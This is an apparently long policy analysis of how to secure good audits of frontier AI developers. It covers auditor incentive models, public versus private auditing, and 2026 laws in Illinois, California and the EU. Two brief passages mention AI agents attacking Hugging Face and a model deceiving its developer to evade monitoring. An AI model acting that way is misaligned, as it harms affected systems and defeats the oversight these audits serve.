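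Some details would have to change for AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year if they need a long time to get to know a client, as they clearly would with frontier AI companies. Random assignment is also less attractive when auditors differ greatly in skill. If a country had five AI auditors and only two were good, random assignment would send most companies to a bad one.

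Assigning auditors to clients would not solve the problem in Bova and colleagues' model either, because careless auditors there earn more under a flat payment even when they don't compete for clients. Gujarat's auditors only had to start using equipment and skills they were already supposed to have. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that incentives can make a capable auditor honest, but none of these studies tested whether incentives can persuade an auditor to spend years building an ability it lacks.

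Reputation is the weakest of the three supports. It did help in Gujarat, but in large part because the government was enforcing the rules directly. The pollution board itself inspected about 80% of the factories in the study each year, and cut off the power or water of around 10%. A clean factory therefore had good reason to pay extra for an auditor that the board trusted. An AI company has less reason to do so where no regulator inspects its systems or is likely to punish it.

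## Would it be better for the government to do the auditing itself?

A government that employed its own auditors would not have to judge private ones or work out how to pay them. Its auditors would have no clients to please, and companies could not shop around for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues compare a government auditor with private auditors under the vigilant incentive, where the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if the auditor misses a danger. They conclude that private auditors do better when nobody knows how risky AI is, because they give up when auditing does no good, whereas a government auditor carries on.

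### Why giving up can be useful

In the comparison, the government auditor has a detection rate of 0.6, the same as a good private auditor, but never goes through the long bad periods that private auditors do. Bova and colleagues therefore find that government auditing ends unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone. This slightly overstates its effect, because the paper appears to omit the speed advantage from the payoffs. With the speed advantage included, some companies would still cut corners near the bottom of the zone, at risks between 0.33 and about 0.52.

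The problem arises below the dilemma zone, where companies as a group gain from taking the risk. The table shows each company's average payoff when the speed advantage is 1.5. The figures follow from the model's payoffs but do not appear in the paper.

| Risk of disaster | No effective auditor | Government auditor | Private auditors, vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (below the dilemma zone) | 60 | 44 | Close to 60 |
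| 0.6 (inside the dilemma zone) | 30 | 49 | About 42 |

At a risk of 0.2, cutting corners is still the better choice for companies even with a 60% chance of being caught. The government auditor catches many of them and slows them down, so each company loses about 16, but none becomes more careful. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation, which means slowing companies down when society would gain from letting them take the risk.

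With a payment of 1.2, good auditing loses money when every client cuts corners, so private auditors stop investing in quality. Nothing then prevents the companies from taking the risk.

In the table, a government auditor is worth 7 more per company than private auditors inside the dilemma zone and 16 less below it. If those were the only two possibilities, a government would need to be about 70% sure that the industry was in the dilemma zone for its own auditor to be the better choice. It would seldom be that sure, and Bova and colleagues refer to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people understand a technology's effects only once it is too entrenched to control easily.

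### How strict should auditing be?

The same concern about overregulation leads Bova and colleagues to recommend auditors that are good but not too good. Companies cut corners where society would prefer safety if the detection rate is low, but play safe even where the risk is worth taking if it is very high. A rate of around 0.6 brings their choices closest to what society wants, and restoring the missing speed advantage raises this best rate only to about 0.65.

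No government can set an auditor's detection rate so precisely. Bova and colleagues accept this and advise encouraging the highest rate possible, since flaws in new technology are hard to find anyway. If auditors became too strict, the government could tell them to check less often or penalise companies more lightly, as long as the companies still fixed the faults.

The payment is easier to control. Society's gain from auditing jumps once the payment passes the profit gap of 1. Above about 2.78, good auditing is profitable even when every client cuts corners, so auditors keep catching companies below the dilemma zone, as a government auditor would, instead of giving up there. The best payment in the model is therefore a little above the profit gap. It leaves more bad auditors in the dilemma zone than a higher payment would, but avoids most of the overregulation.

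That advice assumes the government discovers every missed danger. If it discovers only half, both limits double, and the payment should be between 2 and about 5.6. A payment that looks too large may therefore be barely enough to make good auditing worthwhile.

The preference for small payments also depends on Bova and colleagues' scoring, which treats every risk from 0 to 1 and every speed advantage from 1 to 5 as equally likely. About 60% of those combinations lie below the dilemma zone and 27% inside it, so a strict auditor is bound to look expensive. Someone who thought frontier AI was probably in the dilemma zone would want larger payments and might well prefer a government auditor.

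### What if outsiders get hurt?

So far, the comparison includes only what happens to the AI companies. But if somebody uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm.

Suppose cutting corners harms outsiders by an average of 30 per period, which is 20% of what the prize is worth to a company that reaches it quickly. At a risk of 0.2, two companies that cut corners still make 120 between them, but subtracting the harm to outsiders leaves society with 90. Two safe companies would make 98. Safety is now better for society, but private auditors still give up, because the harm to outsiders changes neither their pay nor their clients' behaviour.

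In their main comparison, Bova and colleagues find that auditors give up where companies are right to take risks, and they present this as a failsafe. But the companies are right to take those risks only because they bear all the consequences. When other people bear some of them, auditors may give up where the public most needs protection.

Bova and colleagues no longer consider overregulation an important concern once outside harm is large enough, for example 20% of the benefit to society of having new AI as soon as possible. Larger payments, higher detection rates and fines for negligent auditors all become easier to justify. They also consider disasters that hurt the whole industry, perhaps by provoking a government backlash. These disasters widen the dilemma zone and make auditing more valuable. Nobody has measured the outside harm from frontier AI, but a 20% threshold is not high for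 systems that might help someone build a biological weapon.

A government auditor would not automatically solve the problem. At a risk of 0.2, a detection rate of 0.6 slows companies down without making them safe, and the auditor would need a rate above about 0.82 to deter them all. But a government could pay for that higher rate, whereas private auditors on a small payment would already have left.

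The model's government auditor is also unusually rigid, because it punishes every shortcut it finds. A real inspector could excuse a company for skipping a pointless test. A government auditor could also use the options that Bova and colleagues suggest for overly strict private auditors, such as lighter penalties. A real government might still be too strict, because the public is more likely to blame officials for a disaster than for a delay.

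Private auditors are less flexible in practice than in the model, where they can become good as soon as that is profitable. A firm that had dismissed its engineers while AI seemed harmless might need years to replace them, and more dangerous systems could arrive in the meantime. A public body that had kept its staff would be ready to audit those systems.

The remaining assumption is that the government is as skilled as a good private auditor. Bova and colleagues don't model what it would cost to reach that level of skill.

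### Where governments already do the checking

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the auditing in nine regimes, eight American and one European. They cover aircraft, medical devices, company accounts, credit ratings, radio equipment, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each regime, the paper examines who writes the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

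Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the information is sensitive, checking is costly, the risks are uncertain and the harm would fall on outsiders. They also do more where a few companies dominate the industry, since there are fewer audits to carry out. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved at every stage. For radio equipment, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government mainly supervises them.

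Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for governments. The government first assesses how critical an audit is, based on the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking. It then considers who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit, or could acquire them most efficiently, and picks the type of auditor that fits. For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internal workings or concern national security. Private auditors could review company procedures and run standard benchmarks under public supervision.

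Stein and colleagues describe what governments do, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how effective the regimes are or show what causes the differences between them. Some individual factors also fit the pattern poorly. In their appendix, they rate information about radio equipment as highly sensitive, although private bodies do most of the checking, and information about medical devices as not very sensitive, although a public agency does much of it. The pattern appears only when they combine the factors. On a scale from 1 to 3, their average is 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity, 1.43 for company accounts, and anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86 for advanced AI. How strongly the study supports public auditing of AI therefore depends on how dangerous one already thinks AI is.

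The staffing figures are more immediately useful. Stein and colleagues counted the public employees who work on audits in several American regimes, then scaled the numbers to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion, their figure for the United States in 2024:

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
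| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a large country might need hundreds of public auditors for advanced AI if the risks stay high. They acknowledge that their estimates are rough, and the nuclear figure comes from scaling up a team of about 40. For company accounts, the table greatly understates how many people it takes to supervise private auditors, because it counts two officials at the American financial regulator but not the staff of the PCAOB, the board that inspects those auditors.

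### What public auditors could do in 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the public bodies that test frontier AI. The Commission's *Article 92*, an official guide to part of the AI Act, explains that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access that may include the source code. According to the law firm CMS, the draft of the detailed rules also covered a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

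Since 2 August the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

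The Commission has far fewer people than it needs to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Stein and colleagues estimated that each of four demanding kinds of test, such as having experts attack a model, could take 10 to 100 people a full month if the risks were high. At that rate, all four tests on a single model would occupy the whole unit for between five weeks and eleven months. Those estimates date from 2024, and AI agents can now do much of the reading, but running them costs money too.

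Inspection powers also help only if inspectors know where to look. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Chinese news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

In the United States, developers decide whether to take part in government testing. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the government to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The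 order explicitly creates no licence or compulsory approval. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the government withdrew it after industry complained.

The American body that specialises in testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The whole budget would pay for the computing in about 25 investigations like the one METR did of the Hugging Face attack, leaving nothing for salaries.

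Britain's AI Security Institute has something like $80 million a year, but it can't make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. A skilled public auditor without legal powers can lose its access whenever a company finds testing inconvenient. The Commission has strong powers but a small staff.

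### Who checks the government's auditor?

Bova and colleagues assume that a government auditor always invests in quality. But voters and legislators can't easily tell a good public audit from a bad one either, and a public body can lose its best staff or its independence without outsiders noticing.

Recent American experience shows how this can happen. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress have asked why its reports on AI systems no longer appear. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to the White House informally. ABC News reported that critics fear the government could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

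The testing scheme is just as hard to judge from outside. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and the government later refused to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). American car inspectors publish their crash-test results, so anyone can question their methods. Nobody outside the government can do that with the AI framework, although some secrecy about hacking tests is sensible.

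The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI companies for money. They would still depend on the government, so they would protect against industry pressure better than against political pressure.

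Public auditors can also come to share the industry's view of its own risks, especially if they used to work in it. But a handful of private frontier auditors would be no harder to capture, and their fees would give them another reason to go easy on AI companies. A public body faces less commercial pressure, though a change of government is more likely to disrupt its work.

### The private scheme needs public auditors too

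A government still has to build this expertise if it chooses the vigilant incentive. It has to discover what private auditors missed, and the ways to do this, such as repeating audits or reading the auditors' files, require people who could do a good audit themselves. Bova and colleagues therefore describe private auditing and government regulation as complements rather than substitutes.

Private auditors reduce the number of audits the government has to do itself. Suppose five frontier companies each release four models a year, and the government repeats half of the audits. It would have to carry out ten good audits a year, and with twice the staff it could do all twenty and would not need private auditors. If 1,000 companies needed an audit, the government could hardly repeat 500, but it could repeat a small share and threaten to revoke careless auditors' licences. Large AI companies also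 sell into many markets, and Bova and colleagues warn that a government may overlook the market with the weakest checks. Private auditors spread across those markets might notice more.

The case for public auditing is therefore strongest for the few most capable models, where audits are rare, the information is sensitive and outsiders could suffer most of the harm. It is much weaker for the thousands of ordinary products built on those models.

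The division could change over time. In aviation and medical devices, according to Stein and colleagues, public bodies learned enough from their continuing access to companies to write standard procedures, and private auditors then took over more of the work. A government that began by auditing frontier models itself could later write procedures and hand over work in the same way, and by then it would employ people who could recognise a good audit.

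## How do current laws and proposals try to secure good audits?

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, and California passed two laws to regulate the auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three laws, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). But an AI company can support audits of the whole industry and still look for a lenient auditor for itself, so a lot depends on the laws' rules for choosing, paying and disciplining auditors.

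| Law | Must companies get an audit? | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Evidence of the auditor's quality | What the auditor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Experience of working with frontier safety experts | All penalties fall on the developer |
| California SB 813 | No | Normally the company | Staff, methods and independence, under rules due by January 2028 | A state title |
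| California AB 1405 | No | Normally the company | The auditor's description of its own methods | From 2029, the right to sell certain audits |

### Illinois requires an audit every year

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Skadden. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year.

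The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor doesn't need a licence, but it must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety.

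This is mostly a governance audit, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, and the developer writes its own framework. Suppose a developer promises to test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and chooses 200 questions. The auditor can confirm that the developer asked all 200, but the developer may have done what it promised even if the questions are too easy to reveal the danger.

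The same part of the law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor might test whether a developer's claims about its model are true. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the law does not require the auditor to test the model. A cheaper auditor could read only the claims and the supporting documents.

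The auditor will have better access than most outside evaluators have had, because the developer must show it everything reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make the audit harder to check, because an inspector may later find little record of what the auditor looked at beyond the auditor's own account of its methods.

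The state may not see the full report either. Developers send the authorities a redacted copy, and the law allows them to keep the redactions if officials ask for access. (Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some of them.)

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger reason to comply. A poor audit is harder to punish than a missing one, because a developer that hired an auditor with suitable experience and published the report on time would appear to have met its obligations.

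An auditor that misses a danger keeps its fee, and the developer can hire it again. The state may learn about some misses, because developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include cases where, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such reports could expose a bad audit before anybody gets hurt. But officials have no duty to compare an incident with the last audit, and their annual public summary will leave out names, so investors and customers will not learn from it whose auditor missed the danger.

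### California will give some auditors a title

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires any company to get an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates the title of independent verification organisation (IVO) for AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for awarding and revoking the title. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, can assess risks and can manage conflicts of interest.

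Those criteria mainly describe what goes into an audit. Two applicants could have equally qualified staff and impressive methods even if one detects 60% of dangers and the other 20%. This is the usual worry about accreditation, and the text doesn't resolve it.

It does leave the agency room to do better. The listed criteria are only a minimum, and the agency can demand documents to verify an application, so it could probably require applicants to show how they performed on planted flaws. Much will depend on the working groups that advise the agency, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may know better than anyone which auditors are good, but the audits will examine their employers, who may prefer a standard that most auditors can pass.

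Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application. It does not have to list the dangers it found or those it later turned out to have missed, so legislators could read every report without learning whether an IVO had ever detected a danger.

An early version of the bill would have made official approval much more valuable. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified AI model caused injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to seek it from the most lenient approved body, because every certificate would have created the same presumption.

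Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. This gives developers less reason to buy an audit but slightly more reason to buy a good one, because if an audit was superficial, the victim's lawyers can point that out.

The agency can also suspend or end an IVO's designation. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, poor records, misleading statements and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the auditor's competence, which could include missing an obvious danger. But an auditor can't lose more from this than the designation is worth. If the designation brings in an extra $50,000 a year, the threat of losing it may not justify spending $500,000 on better tools. The designation could also bring in nothing, because no company has to hire an IVO.

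### Would California's rules allow a clawback?

Under SB 813, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but it may not accept terms that make "any payment or the amount of any payment" depend on the results of its assessment. This rule matters for the vigilant incentive, in which the government takes back its payment if the auditor misses a danger.

This clearly rules out a bonus for a clean report and a bounty for each danger found. It is less certain whether this rules out a clawback.

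The case for allowing a clawback is that every auditor receives the same payment whatever it reports, and loses it only if later evidence shows that the report was wrong. The payment therefore depends on the accuracy of the assessment rather than its result. The rule also appears in a passage about preventing financial relationships from influencing an auditor's judgment, and a clawback influences the auditor mainly by giving it a reason to investigate more thoroughly.

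The case against is that only an auditor that fails to report a danger can lose its payment for missing one. Suppose the payment is 1.2 and the government takes it back after 5% of clean reports. A clean report is then worth 1.14 on average, while a report that correctly identifies every danger is worth the full 1.2. An unsure auditor would therefore have a small financial reason to report a danger, so a court that read the words strictly could say that the auditor's payment depended on its results.

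The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but a government would be unwise to base a payment scheme on it when the legislature could clarify the rule in one sentence. A government could also use incentives that the rule may not cover. The rule begins with payments from the assessed company, so it may not apply to money from the state. A fine set by law may not count as a payment term that an auditor accepts. A bonus for finding planted flaws would depend on how the auditor did in a test, not on what it concluded about a client.

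Illinois's rule is narrower because it bars only the developer from tying an auditor's payment to the audit's result. The rule would allow the state to pay auditors itself and take the money back if they missed a problem.

A clawback between the auditor and its client would be of little use in either state, because the client could get its money back only by revealing that it had cut corners.

### A register of auditors

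California's other law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, 2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" AI audits, which examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The law might therefore not cover an investigation like METR's study of the Hugging Face attack, although skill matters most in technical work of that kind.

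To register, an auditor submits a description of itself of up to 500 words, its certifications, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The last requirement could be useful, because an auditor that advertised a 90% detection rate would have to explain how it knew. But auditors can avoid it by making no such claims, and they can redact trade secrets. There is no exam, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

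The rules for conducting audits are stronger. A report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access, which makes it harder to present a brief look as a full examination. The auditor must also keep the evidence for its conclusions for ten years. If a danger later came to light, an investigator could use this evidence to reconstruct the audit, provided the client had let the auditor copy it.

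Anybody can report an auditor for misconduct, and the law forbids auditors from preventing their employees from doing so or retaliating against those who do. This may prove the law's most valuable feature, because an auditor's staff know how much work went into each audit.

The agency may investigate after a complaint. It can remove an auditor that broke the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Removal would be more serious than losing the IVO title, because the auditor could no longer sell covered audits at all.

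The law requires a competent team and the use of widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, but missing a danger is not in itself a violation. An auditor that carefully followed a weak standard and overlooked something important would probably have broken no rule.

The law makes an exception for licensed accountants, who can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence. California's accountancy board handles complaints against them. This makes sense for much of the work, because accountants have long experience of checking companies' internal controls. But an accountancy board is not well equipped to judge a dispute over whether an auditor should have noticed that a model was deceiving its developer.

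A register could also be expensive to run. The state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the annual budget of the federal centre that tests AI models. The final law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. A non-profit with 20 staff might not be able to afford that, though a large accounting firm easily could.

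### Independent of whom?

All three laws require auditors to be independent but let the client hire them. In an October 2026 CalMatters report, republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, Khari Johnson quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405. She said evaluators had told her they were cautious because they wanted the companies to invite them back, and she wondered what they were leaving out of their reports as a result.

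AB 1405 prohibits some conflicts of interest. An auditor may not evaluate a system it helped to build. It may not assign people to audit a company if they had an important role there in the matter under review during the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not look for a job with the client until they have finished.

Earlier drafts of that last rule barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them apply the next day. AI companies are among the most likely future employers of anyone who can test a frontier model, so the prospect of a job could influence an auditor almost as much as an actual offer.

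The law also provides that reasonable pay for an audit is not, by itself, a conflict of interest. Without this clause, clients could not pay auditors at all. But the law does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, calling for standards for independent evaluators. The letter set out conditions for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry, to each other and to donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy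 and ethics, and a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce.

These links don't show that any particular audit was biased. In a field of a few hundred specialists, some overlap is unavoidable, and people who have worked at AI companies know where to look for problems. The links matter more when one auditor checks another's work, because the back-checker may hesitate to embarrass an organisation that shares its funders or board members. The conflict rules in the three laws mainly cover ties between auditor and client, so they would do little to prevent that hesitation.

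Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the regulator, so the plant can't replace them. An embedded evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill would see more than a visiting auditor but might have even more to lose by publishing an unwelcome finding.

Governor Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend, in November 2026, whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies developing the most powerful AI, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. The second question matters at least as much, because embedded evaluators can also do poor work.

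Auditors also have a commercial interest in these laws and proposals. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, was among the registered supporters of SB 813. It may sincerely believe in audits, but laws like these could also bring it more customers.

### Plans in Washington and London

After the summer's attacks by AI agents, Lost Coast Outpost reported that the chief executives of leading AI companies had promised to let outside auditors evaluate their models. This promise creates some demand for audits, but the companies can still choose auditors that suit them, and nobody has to penalise an auditor that misses something.

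A draft federal law would go much further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO and give it prompt access to staff and unredacted records. The IVO would check their compliance twice a year and assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate.

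A federal centre would set the qualifications for IVOs, receive their audit results, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. This would fill several gaps in the Illinois law. The auditor would have to judge the framework as well as whether the developer followed it, and could lose its licence. Developers would need a licensed auditor, so auditors would have a reason to keep their licences. As the committee describes the draft, though, the developer would still hire the IVO, and the centre would need its own way to find dangers that audits missed.

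Britain has focused first on the auditing profession rather than on AI companies. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which set out plans for a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. These could later support professional certification. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assessing AI. The fund could help auditors develop tools that clients would not pay for, and so narrow the gap in profits between good and bad auditors. But the roadmap does not require developers to buy audits, and a voluntary code of ethics does little to deter careless auditing.

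### Inspect the auditors, fund them or make them liable?

There are three main proposals for making audits better.

One proposal is to create a public body that inspects auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, as Raji, Xu and colleagues did for audits of algorithms in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). California's agency will have some of the same powers under AB 1405, but the law has it investigate after somebody complains, and a lenient auditor's clients are unlikely to complain. An oversight body could instead inspect every auditor's files regularly, as the PCAOB does for audits of company accounts.

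The body could be small, since it would have perhaps ten auditors to inspect, but it would still have to compete for the few people skilled enough to judge an audit. Without agreed standards, it might spend its time checking that records were complete. An auditor could then pass every inspection by keeping complete records, even if its tests were unlikely to find problems.

The second proposal is a clearinghouse, an organisation that would stand between companies and evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists suggested one in September 2026 that would accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic suggests something similar in a policy framework that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. It would license evaluators and pay them from government money or a common pool, so that they do not depend on any one developer. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be generally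 free to publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because its law lets the state divide the cost of running the scheme among large frontier developers. If there were five equal developers and a good audit cost $2 million, a levy of $2 million on each would pay for all five audits. Developers would pay no more than if they bought audits of the same quality themselves, and none could threaten to withhold its auditor's fee.

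A clearinghouse would weaken the tie between auditor and client, but it would not necessarily make audits better. If every accredited evaluator received the same sum, a careless one would still make more profit than a careful one. The clearinghouse would have to test evaluators on planted flaws or repeat some of their audits, and stop funding the ones that did badly. Evaluators that relied on the clearinghouse for most of their income might also avoid criticising whoever ran it, whether that was the government or a board with members from industry.

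The third proposal is to make auditors liable for careless work. The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet and two similar organisations asked for auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence in a letter against AB 1405, which the committee quotes. California's laws only provide for removing the auditor or its title and referring cases to other authorities. They don't set a fine for a careless audit or entitle a victim to compensation from the auditor. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify its results, which at least makes clear who is responsible.

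Liability has one advantage over accreditation because it depends on what the auditor missed rather than on its staff and equipment. But it works only if somebody discovers the miss, and small auditors can't afford large claims. A modest fine, or a deposit that the auditor forfeits if it was negligent, would be more realistic than making it pay for a disaster.

These proposals depend on each other. An oversight body's inspections could supply the evidence that a clearinghouse needs to stop funding a bad auditor, or that a court needs to find the auditor negligent. If a government could afford only one, inspections would probably be the best place to start, because the other two need someone who can tell whether an audit was any good.

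### Is it too soon to regulate auditors?

In their letter, the industry groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources to carry out complex audits. On that view, a state that sets up an official scheme now will approve methods that do not work yet.

This objection has some merit. An official title may reassure the public even when the auditor does not deserve it. California's laws require notices disclaiming any endorsement, but these will not entirely prevent the problem. Early rules can also last longer than they should. If the agency approves a set of tests in 2028, auditors will invest in those tests and may resist replacing them.

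But auditors are scarce partly because legislators have waited to require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several California bills that contained audit requirements until legislators removed them, including the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Legislators hesitate to require audits while there are few auditors, but without a requirement, few people have reason to become auditors. Illinois has tried to solve this problem by requiring audits from about 18 months after the governor signed the law. That gives auditors time to hire people, though probably not enough to settle on good standards.

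The July 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI in every industry, from health care to transport. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to do this. The final law partly addresses that objection by relying on the agency and its working groups instead of a commission. The agency also no longer has to publish an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. The final law focuses on whether the auditor is qualified to assess risk, rather than on whether a system has achieved an acceptable level of risk, as the earlier bill did. This is easier for a state agency to manage, but it is further from what the public wants to know.

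TechNet warned that developers would face conflicting rules in different states, and there are related proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. A single federal system would be simpler and would give auditors a larger market, but it would be harder to correct if it were badly designed. Different state schemes could show which methods work if the states published comparable evidence about what their auditors found and missed, but neither Illinois nor California has required this.

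The trade groups represent companies that would have to pay for and undergo audits, so they have a reason to call any scheme premature. But their description of the auditing industry is close to what auditors themselves report.

### Demand without quality, and quality without demand

The Illinois law creates demand for audits by requiring large developers to buy one every year, but it gives auditors much less reason to do them well. The developer can choose the cheapest auditor that meets the experience requirement, and the auditor loses nothing under the law if it misses a danger.

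California has done more to regulate audit quality, although its laws create little demand for audits. AB 1405 gives auditors a reason to avoid conflicts of interest, keep good records and admit what they did not examine. SB 813 could give them a reason to become better at finding dangers, but only if the agency tests for this skill and companies want to hire auditors with the title.

The California and Illinois laws may strengthen each other. Illinois copied much of California's 2025 frontier law, so a developer may well want one auditor to check its compliance in both states. That auditor would probably have to register in California, and if it were removed from the register, it could lose the Illinois work as well. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept similar audits prepared for other purposes where practicable, which would make a combined audit cheaper.

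Illinois, however, will start requiring audits in January 2028, the same month that California's rules for IVOs are due, and California will not require auditors to register until a year later. Developers will therefore have to choose their first auditors before either California scheme has run long enough to help them identify good ones.
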